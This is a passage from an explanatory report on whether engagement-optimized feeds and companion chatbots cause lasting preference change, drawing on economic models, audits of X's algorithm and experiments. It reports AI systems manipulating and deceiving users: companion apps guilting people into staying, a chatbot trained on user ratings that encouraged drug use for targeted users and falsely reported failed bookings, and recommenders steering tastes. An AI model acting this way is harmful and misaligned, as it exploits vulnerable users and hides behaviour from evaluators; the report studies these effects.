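# Compulsive use of engagement-optimized feeds and companion chatbots as hard-to-reverse preference change

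## What it means for heavy use to be a lasting change in what people want

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders for each user, as on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies often optimize both for engagement, which means choosing or training the system's outputs to increase measured use, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. Some people think this gives users more of what they like, while others think it leads to use that people cannot control and changes what they want, perhaps permanently.

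In January Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper, watches short videos for about twenty minutes after dinner, then reads or phones her sister. By June she watches for ninety minutes most evenings and has not picked up her novel since March. What explains the change? The question would be the same if she had spent the time telling a chatbot about her day.

Perhaps the feed got better because more people now post about the things Ruth likes and the algorithm picks out those posts more accurately. In that case, her tastes haven't changed, and she would have watched ninety minutes of the June feed if someone had offered it to her in January.

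Ruth may instead have formed a habit. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) defines habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, because the person has repeated the act in the presence of that cue. Ruth's cue is sitting on the sofa after the dishes, and she picks up her phone before she has decided to.

Or she cannot stick to a plan. Every morning she resolves to watch for only twenty minutes, and every evening she chooses one more video over her book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this inconsistency with a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Ruth's preference switches to the video as the moment of choice approaches, and back to the book by breakfast. A tiring spring at work, or more tempting videos, would be enough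 to make her watch for longer in the evenings.

Ruth's tastes may instead have changed. In that case, if a friend asked her while her phone was in another room, she would now choose an evening of videos over an evening with a novel, though in January she would have chosen the novel. If she got the January feed back, she would still watch more of it than she did then.

These explanations overlap, because a better feed encourages repetition, repetition builds habits, and practice can cultivate a taste. But they call for different remedies. If Ruth uses the feed more because it improved, nothing needs fixing. Charging the phone in the kitchen might break a habit, and a time limit that she sets each morning might help her keep to a plan. Neither would do much to reverse a change in taste, and if Ruth's tastes had changed, she might see no reason to try.

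### Preference, compulsion and endorsement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers one thing to another. Here the comparison is between videos and the novel or the phone call. The entry also describes a long dispute over whether preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices or only a summary of the choices themselves. Many economists have taken the summary view, on which Ruth's extra seventy minutes show that she preferred the extra viewing. Asking whether people do things they do not want to do only makes sense if preferences are states of mind, so "preference" has that meaning here.

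Preference change is then a change in what a person wants, not in what is on offer or what she believes. If Ruth drops the novel because a colleague told her the second half is dull, she has learned something about the book, and her taste for good stories is intact. The distinction is sometimes hard to draw. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, addictions, fashions and the effects of marketing all fit stable tastes once one allows for changes in prices and income. By similar reasoning, Ruth may have wanted relaxation all along and become more efficient at getting it from videos. Under either description, she turns down an evening in June that she would have picked in January, given the same options and information.

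It also matters which of a person's wants have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from short-term urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Ruth may crave videos at nine in the evening and still think of herself as a reader. A feed that had changed only the craving would have affected her much less than one that had changed what she cares about.

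Compulsive use is use that continues against the person's own intention to use less. The term is not a diagnosis, and whether such use is an addiction is a separate clinical question. Heavy use need not be compulsive. If Ruth plans to watch for ninety minutes and does, she is a heavy user with no trouble controlling herself. Compulsive use also need not involve a change in preferences, since Ruth may want exactly what she wanted in January but fail more often to act on it.

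A person endorses what she now wants if, on reflection, she approves of wanting it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 example of the unwilling addict appears in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019). This addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and she wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasts her with an addict who has the same conflicting desires but no preference about which one she acts on. Ruth could resemble either addict, or she could want her videos and be glad that she does.

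No definition removes the problem that when Ruth reflects in June, after five months with the feed, her standards may have changed along with her tastes. She now approves of a change that would have dismayed her in January. Philosophers sometimes appeal to the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to find out what those are. The best available practice is probably to ask people both before and after, and to treat a disagreement between the two answers as a finding. A change in preferences is not harmful in itself. People learn to love opera, and as Kanwal and Tran point out, schools set out to shape what children value.

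### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Suppose the company holds a perfect log of Ruth's evenings. It still cannot read the right explanation off the log.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The guest might have welcomed more salad. In their model, a user goes through items one at a time. After each item there is a probability *q* that her reflective self still wants more; once that self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. With every item, she gives up whatever she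 could have gained by doing something else.

An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that Ruth wants and *p*/(1 − *p*) that she does not. Suppose a wanted item is worth 3 to her, and the time that any item takes is worth 1. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, she watches 10 items on average, for a net benefit of 20. The company then changes the feed, and its log shows that her average session has doubled to 20 items. If the change raised *q* to 0.95, she wanted all 20 items and her net benefit doubled to 40. If it left *q* alone and raised *p* to about 0.91, she wanted only 10 of the 20 and her net benefit halved to 10.

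Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data of the same kind would not solve the observer's problem. They imagine someone who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to split that behaviour into what the person wants and a "planner" that converts wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Ruth's evenings fit equally well with her loving videos and planning competently, hating videos and reliably doing what she likes least, or wanting nothing at all and scrolling regardless. Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives an account about as simple as the sensible one, and some of the absurd accounts are simpler still.

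Choosing between the four explanations requires an assumption about how people go wrong, and the behaviour itself can't supply it. People share many such assumptions, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Kleinberg and colleagues openly count the preferences of the forward-looking self as the person's real ones. Anyone who trusts Ruth's morning plan over her evening tapping does the same. Given such an assumption, researchers can learn a lot by intervening. The four explanations predict different results if researchers let her set a limit in advance, move her phone, restore the old feed, or have her choose on a Sunday for the week ahead.

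Asking a user what she wants also helps, though less than one might hope. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options, so a questionnaire may partly create the preference it records.

### How long a change lasts, and where it sits

Persistence is how much of an effect remains after its cause is gone, and for how long. Suppose Ruth deletes the app on the first of July. If she is back with her novel that week, the effect ended with the exposure. If she is restless through July, reaches for the phone out of habit, and only by October spends her evenings as she used to, the effect faded. If a year later she still cannot settle into a book and would choose videos on any free evening, the effect stayed. "Hard to reverse" covers effects that stay and those that fade only slowly or with great hardship for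 the person.

Deliberate changes in behaviour often fade. Wood and Neal (2016) describe a "triangular relapse pattern" in programmes for weight loss, gym attendance, exercise and quitting smoking, in which behaviour improves during the programme and then slides back toward where it began. In schooling, the review *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* concludes that fade-out is widespread and often coexists with persistence. It would be good news for someone worried about feeds if the tastes they induce faded in the same way. They may not, because those programmes mostly push people toward things they find effortful, and watching videos is not effortful.

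A short follow-up can make a change look more or less reversible than it is, because researchers who stop measuring after four weeks cannot tell an effect that is fading slowly from one that will last. A dormant habit can also make a change look more reversible than it is. Gardner and colleagues suggest that a habit weakens without disappearing when a person stops acting on it, and can revive when the old cues return. By October, Ruth's evenings may look just like they did in January, but if she reinstalls the app, she could be back at ninety minutes within a week.

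It is better to compare Ruth's preferences in October with what they would have been had she never used the feed, rather than with her preferences in January. Tastes drift anyway with age, season and company. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures shifts in users' preferences against how those preferences would have changed without the recommender.

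Heavy use can last because a person has changed or because her surroundings have. Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, name four ways an effect can outlast the intervention that caused it: people form habits, they change what or how they think, they face different costs in future, or something outside them keeps reinforcing the behaviour. The first two are changes in Ruth herself, while the last two are largely changes in her surroundings. By June she follows two hundred accounts, her friends swap clips all day, she has let her Thursday reading group lapse, and her sister has got used to not hearing from her. Someone with the tastes Ruth had in January would probably watch a lot of videos too in those circumstances.

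Lasting behaviour is weak evidence of a lasting change in the person. Volpp and Loewenstein (2020) complain in *What is a habit?* that people routinely infer a habit from sustained behaviour when social influence, learning, an altered choice environment or the discovery of a taste would explain it equally well. Discovery is particularly tricky. If Ruth would always have enjoyed videos about furniture restoration but had never come across any, she learned something about herself from the feed, which is closer to a change of belief than of preference.

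Changes in a person's surroundings can be as hard to undo as changes in their mind. A lapsed friendship, for example, may not come back. Other changes in surroundings are easy to undo. A company could quickly delete the viewing history its algorithm uses to pick Ruth's videos, or a chatbot's stored memory of past conversations, because these records are on its own servers.

### Reading an experiment

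Nobody can observe the Ruth who never used the feed, so researchers use other people to estimate what she would have been like. In an experiment, they randomly assign some people to a treatment, such as a month without the app, and others to a control group. Apart from the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance, so researchers can use the control group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment, as Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* explains. If the groups differ at the end of the month but match a year later, the treatment no longer affects that outcome on average, even if both groups have changed a lot since the start. An especially important limitation here is that when a few hundred scattered people leave a platform for an experiment, their friends stay on it, so most of their surroundings hardly change.

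Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. If evening viewing averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 4 minutes. On a bell-shaped scale, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. This is small for any one person, but it adds up across a hundred million users. It is also an average, so 4 extra minutes for everybody looks the same as 40 extra minutes for one person in ten and none for the rest. If compulsive use is concentrated in a minority, a small average effect could hide a large effect on that minority.

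Three claims about feeds and companion chatbots need testing, and evidence for one of them is often presented as evidence for another:

- People use these systems more than they would choose to. The evidence for this is a gap between use and what people plan, or would pay to limit.
- Using the systems has changed what people want. Showing this takes a comparison with similar people who did not use them, on a measure that the quality of the feed and the pull of the moment do not distort.
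- The change is hard to undo. Here someone has to take the system away or alter it, and then keep measuring for long enough.

The first can be true while the other two are false. This would be so if Ruth used the app for longer than she planned every night but was reading her novel again a week after deleting it. The case for strict limits on how far AI may influence preferences depends most on the third, because people who can easily undo a change are free to find out later whether they wanted it.

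## How training for engagement can reward changing the user

### What happens when Ruth opens the feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its main recommender feed. Suppose Ruth has an account. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, this is what the software does when she opens the app:

1. It gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows, and others come from a search of the whole network for posts similar to those she has engaged with before.
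2. It drops posts that she has already seen, that are too old, or that come from people she has blocked.
3. For each remaining post, a neural network takes her history of likes, replies and shares and predicts how likely she is to do each of fifteen things, such as like the post, reply to it, linger on it, follow its author or report it.
4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
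5. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows her the top ones.
6. It records what she does next.

Her response then joins the history that the network uses on her next visit. When engineers retrain the network on everyone's logged responses, her response also slightly changes what other people see.

People still choose the weights, and the choice matters a great deal. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, looks at the formula that Twitter published in 2023. Taken at face value, the formula made a repost worth two likes and a reply worth 27 reposts. Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo of a restored chair, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. If a repost counts as 1, the photo scores 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.26.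 Suppose she also has a 1% chance of liking a taunt from a politician she can't stand, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 5% chance of replying. The taunt scores about 1.37, roughly five times as much as the photo.

The 2023 formula apparently left out pausing on a post while scrolling past. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that rewarding pauses promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at. Pausing is now one of the fifteen actions that X predicts.

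### What happens when she rates a chatbot

A chatbot writes its output rather than selecting it from existing candidates, but developers can train it in a similar cycle. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some users rate the model's replies, and the developers use the rated conversations to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. Then they release the new model and repeat the process. To train for retention, they would replace the ratings with another label, such as whether the user sent another message or came back the next day.

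Companies have good reasons to train models on user ratings. Users rate for free, while paid raters cost money, and a model that pleases its users will probably keep them. But a user rating her own conversation may have just spent half an hour telling the model about her weak spots. The model has no such information about a paid rater, who is usually a stranger to the conversation.

### Features that make it harder to leave

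Companies add features to feeds and companion chatbots that increase use regardless of the ranking or training. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where Ruth might have stopped. Autoplay keeps going unless she decides to stop it. Notifications prompt her to pick up her phone when she isn't using the app.

People often say goodbye to companion chatbots, which gives the apps another opportunity to prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the conversations with the most engaged users. To test how popular apps respond, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each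 response was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of responses as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative responses.

The companion most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions implied that the user was abandoning them, demanded an answer, or tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving. In some responses, the character described physically holding the user back.

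These messages keep people chatting, at least for a minute or two. The researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, people sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics produced between 0.9 and 1.6 messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

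That is good evidence that a chatbot can keep people talking after they mean to stop, but not that anyone's tastes changed. The experiment was also somewhat artificial because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. The audit of the six apps doesn't show where the messages came from. Engineers may have written instructions for them, training for retention may have rewarded them, or the models may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. But the range from 0% to 59% suggests that companies can avoid them if they want to.

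In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to drop the tactics, but a company that judged its chatbot by session length, rather than by use over a year, would keep them.

### Why longer sessions can mean worse ones

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement optimization can hurt users even when the company wants only to make them happy. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.9, Ruth's average session is 10 + *p*/(1 − *p*) items and her net benefit is 20 − *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self. A higher *p* therefore lengthens her sessions and lowers her net benefit.

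If the company makes the feed more compelling without making it better, *p* rises, and each additional item she watches reduces her benefit by 1. When *p* reaches about 0.95, she watches 30 items and gets no net benefit. If *p* rises further, she is better off never opening the app. The reflective self in this model can foresee that, so she quits. The company would see her sessions triple in length and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and prove that the most engaging feed along this path is always worth nothing to the user.

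Higher engagement does not always harm the user. If more compelling videos are also somewhat better, her benefit rises with her viewing for a while before the two diverge. Autoplay can be seen as a way to raise *p*, and how much harm it does depends on what it plays next.

Ruth's tastes stay fixed throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that economic models of addictive substances, unlike theirs, let past consumption affect how much a person enjoys later consumption. So their model explains how people could use a feed more than they would choose to, with no change in what they want.

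Two audits of X suggest that what engages users on a deployed feed differs from what they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of what was then Twitter for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed, and had the person judge all of them in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than the chronological ones. In the version of the study that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline.

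Twitter's experiments had found that people spend much more time on the algorithmic timeline. Yet when Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in each timeline, the algorithm's picks scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and its political picks scored 0.18 lower. If time spent were a good guide to what people want, the difference in ratings should have been much bigger. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, found that the algorithm gave a larger boost to accounts that posted more agitating content and to accounts that Elon Musk replied to.

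Ranking posts by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by each person's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but largely because the new ranking showed fewer tweets from the other political side.

The second audit helps explain the first. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm boosted tended to clash with them. Replies are the likely cause, as they were with Ruth's two posts. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies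 made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values, and the algorithm appeared to give them a lot of weight.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, and some people presumably enjoy an argument. It also describes the feed as it was two years ago. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics in August 2026 that the algorithm no longer favours replies in general. He said that a month earlier the company had multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that rage bait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If he is right, changing one weight greatly reduced the amount of rage bait.

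Some of the same researchers have also tried ranking posts by the values that users say they want in their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking with the engagement-based one, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and found an average of 0.06. People also want things like news and jokes from a feed, not only posts that express their values, so this figure probably overstates how badly the engagement ranking serves them.

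Neither audit tracked whether people's tastes or opinions changed over time, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did so for seven weeks.

### A two-evening example

So far, the software has exploited the gap between Ruth's impulses and her plans without changing her tastes. A stronger claim is that software that maximizes engagement over many steps can get more of it by changing her tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

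Suppose the feed can show two kinds of video, furniture restoration and celebrity feuds. In January, Ruth would watch restoration for 10 minutes in an evening, or feuds for 8. Watching restoration doesn't change her tastes, but an evening of feuds gives her a taste for them, so the next evening she would watch them for 14 minutes.

A short-sighted policy shows whatever she will watch longest tonight. A far-sighted policy maximizes the total over both evenings.

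| Policy | First evening | Second evening | Total minutes | Total by January tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Restoration, 10 | Restoration, 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Far-sighted | Feuds, 8 | Feuds, 14 | 22 | 16 |

The far-sighted policy loses 2 minutes on the first evening but gains 4 on the second. The last column gives how long she would have watched each evening's videos in January, and by that standard the far-sighted policy leaves her worse off. The software can find this policy without any concept of taste, as long as it has enough logs to detect that people who get feuds on Monday watch for longer on Tuesday.

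Engineers can train such policies with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. X's published formula instead scores each post by adding up the predicted reactions to that post alone. But companies also test whole versions of an algorithm against each other and keep those that retain users best, which can favour a version whose advantage takes weeks to appear.

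Researchers have so far shown the far-sighted effect in simulations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which users became more extreme when they saw opposing views. A simple recommender that learned from clicks ended up polarizing them, though nobody had designed it to. Sparr then explicitly rewarded recommenders for shifting users' beliefs, but cautioned that the results do not show that this is happening now.

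### Measuring the shift and penalizing it

The most developed attempt to deal with the problem is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter audit, and three colleagues. They wanted companies to be able to predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users.

A company has only records of what it offered people and what they picked, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 such records from simulated users. At each step, the network estimates a user's current tastes, then predicts their next pick using an assumed rule for how people choose given their tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that inferring tastes from choices requires some such assumption. By feeding the network's predictions back into it, the researchers could simulate how the users' tastes and choices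 would develop under a recommender they had never encountered.

The next problem is to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues listed some changes they considered fairly safe and treated large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define harm. One reference point is the user's initial tastes. The other is how her tastes would have moved if the recommender had shown her items at random, which they call natural shifts. They trained a far-sighted recommender to maximize the sum of three scores for the items a user picks: engagement given her tastes at the time, engagement given her initial tastes, and engagement given the tastes she would have had under random recommendations.

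In Ruth's example, adding the January column to the total gives 38 for the feuds and 40 for restoration, so the penalized policy leaves her alone. In the simulation, the scores were as follows:

| Simulated recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

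The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so much that their earlier selves would have found the items worthless. The penalty prevented most of that change but reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might disagree.

These scores come from recommenders trained with full access to the simulated users. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender only against their learned model of those users, as a company would have to. The learned model gave scores that were too high to the recommenders without a penalty, but it still scored them below the penalized ones.

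These results show that the incentive can operate, and that a penalty can counteract it, in a simulation that the researchers built for the purpose. They gave their simulated users some tastes that made them more predictable and therefore easier to engage, and they chose the set-up so that steering users toward those tastes would increase engagement. Real tastes may be harder to change, or may change in ways that no recommender can exploit. When the paper came out in 2022, nobody had measured how much real feeds change users' tastes in this way.

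### The objection from what people want to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) accept the idea of a penalty but think this one penalizes the wrong thing. It ignores people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as an unwilling addict's wish to act on her desire to abstain. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that got him to like them would shift his preferences far from where they began, and he would be grateful.

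Suppose Ruth has wanted to get into opera for years. A feed that slowly gave her a taste for it would incur the same penalty as one that gave her a taste for feuds. A recommender that stuck to her initial tastes could trap her in tastes she wanted to change. Random recommendations are also a poor standard, because nobody develops their tastes by watching videos at random.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask people, before showing them something, whether they are comfortable with the change it may cause, much as a film classification warns viewers in advance. People also care how they change, and might welcome a taste they had set out to acquire but resent the same taste if a company had instilled it without their knowledge. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could evade the requirement by first changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about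 their own preferences, though they think these are harder to change.

The objection seems right about what makes a change bad, but it is a weaker argument against using the penalty as an alarm. Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe changes is incomplete and will flag some harmless recommenders, but a company could treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Neither proposal is enough on its own. The feed may have shaped Ruth's answer in June, so someone has to predict the change early enough to ask her in January.

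### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested the equivalent worry for chatbots. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been trained to behave safely, through repeated rounds of the thumbs-up cycle. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something destructive such as drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool had failed, and users disliked hearing about it.

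Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. In a more realistic version of the test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to identify those users from how they came across and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

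The obvious remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to three-quarters of the training total, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began to talk people out of travelling instead, which the filter let through.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The finding applies to real chatbots only if such people exist, which is plausible, and if companies train on ratings without better safeguards than those in the study. Williams and colleagues find some support in a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on real raters' judgements taught models to mislead those raters, though the stakes were lower.

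The chatbots also didn't need to plan far ahead. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried sequences of up to ten, training became too unstable to produce more harm. The models mostly learned to exploit wants that the simulated users already had. They didn't learn to cultivate new ones over months, which lasting preference change would require. The manipulative goodbyes of 2025 come from deployed companion apps, but nobody outside the companies knows what training produced them. Trials of relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that act as if they wanted a personal bond, come closer to testing for lasting change in people.

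### Change that nobody aimed at

Short-sighted training can also change users' tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users toward the same tastes as the far-sighted one, only less strongly. In Ruth's example, if she would have watched feuds for 11 minutes in January instead of 8, the short-sighted policy would have shown them on the first evening because they did best that night, and she would have acquired the taste anyway. No part of the software would have represented or aimed at her future tastes.

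Ranking can also change what Ruth wants by changing what other people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, teaches posters what spreads and so gradually changes what there is to read. Milli and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own audit. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promoted them, the chronological timeline was angrier too, and comparing the two feeds understates the algorithm's effect. Even if Ruth switched to the chronological feed, she would still be reading posts by people who had spent years learning what gets replies.

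## Habit and self-control: measuring how much use people would not choose

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Ruth can watch more than she wants on a given evening, but watching a lot one evening has no effect on the next. Economists who study smoking and drinking assume that past use does have an effect, since a cigarette today makes a person want one tomorrow. Combining the two ideas lets researchers estimate how many minutes a day people spend on their phones that they would not have chosen in advance. The best estimate comes from a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults, which also measured how quickly the effect of past use wears off.

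### Addiction without weakness of will

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the classic economic account of how past use affects present use. Past use builds up a stock, which they call consumption capital, that fades over time. A good is addictive for a person if using more of it now leads her to use more of it later. This definition is broad, and Becker and Murphy apply it to jogging and religion as well as heroin. They call an addiction harmful if the stock lowers the person's well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

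The addict in Becker and Murphy's model is rational in the sense that she foresees all of this and follows one consistent plan. If she learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, she smokes less this year so that her habit is weaker when the price rises. Becker and Murphy thought real smokers do look ahead. They cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per person eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Becker, Grossman and Murphy later tested the theory on state cigarette sales from 1955 to 1985 and found the links it implies between past, present and future smoking.

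The theory doesn't allow for compulsive use. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term drawbacks. On this view, Ruth's morning resolutions don't conflict with what she does in the evening, because both are part of one plan. But then she wouldn't want a tool that locks her out of her own apps, let alone pay for one.

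### Adding temptation to the model

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, keep the habit and add a self-control problem. Time runs in periods of three weeks. Ruth's habit stock in the next period depends on her stock and her use in this one:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

Leaving out the time labels, the benefit that she gets in a period, measured in dollars, is

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

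When she plans ahead, she wants to maximize u. At the moment of choice, she acts as if the benefit were u + γx.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x | Use of the apps, in hours a day | 2.55 at the start |
| s | Habit stock, meaning accumulated past use, with older use counting for less | – |
| ρ | Share of the stock and of the latest use that carries over to the next period | 0.30 |
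| η | How quickly each further hour loses value (negative) | −2.68 |
| ζ | How much a bigger habit stock raises the value of another hour | 3.08 |
| φ | Direct effect of the habit stock on well-being, good or bad, apart from its effect on the value of using the apps | Unknown |
| ξ | Value of the first hour to someone with no habit | Varies by person |
| p | Price of an hour | Normally 0 |
| γ | Temptation, the extra pull at the moment of choice | $1.09 an hour |

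If Ruth ignores the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, she keeps going until another minute seems worth nothing to her, which happens at

x = (ξ − p + γ + ζs)/(−η)

Temptation therefore adds γ/(−η) = 1.09/2.68 ≈ 0.41 hours a day, or about 24 minutes, before any effect of habit. Each hour of habit stock adds a further ζ/(−η) ≈ 1.15 hours, a number Allcott and colleagues call λ.

If the model is right about why past use matters, Ruth's preferences have changed, because a bigger s makes her value the same hour of the same feed more. Stigler and Becker could again call her tastes stable, because the formula for u never changes.

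### The 2020 experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that records screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day. They then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

A quarter of the participants could earn about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They learned about the payments three weeks before they started. While the payments ran, these participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. The evidence for habit is that part of this reduction lasted after the payments ended. They used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks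 after that.

Participants knew the payment was coming, so a rational addict would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. The model implies that fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payment began. In the second half of the waiting period, the actual cut was 2 minutes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cut was somewhat larger in the first half, but the theory predicts that it would grow as the payment approached.

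Participants were aware of the habit. When the researchers asked them to forecast their own use, they predicted quite accurately that the payment would still affect it after the payment ended. But Allcott and colleagues estimate that people took only about 10% of the habit into account when choosing their level of use. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to choose as if one's present state will last.

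The other treatment, given to 60% of participants, was a tool for setting daily time limits on apps, such as thirty minutes of Instagram. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When participants reached a limit, the app closed. Depending on their version of the tool, they could extend the limit immediately, could extend it after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, or could not extend it at all. Setting limits was optional and brought no reward. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

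### Would people pay for a limit?

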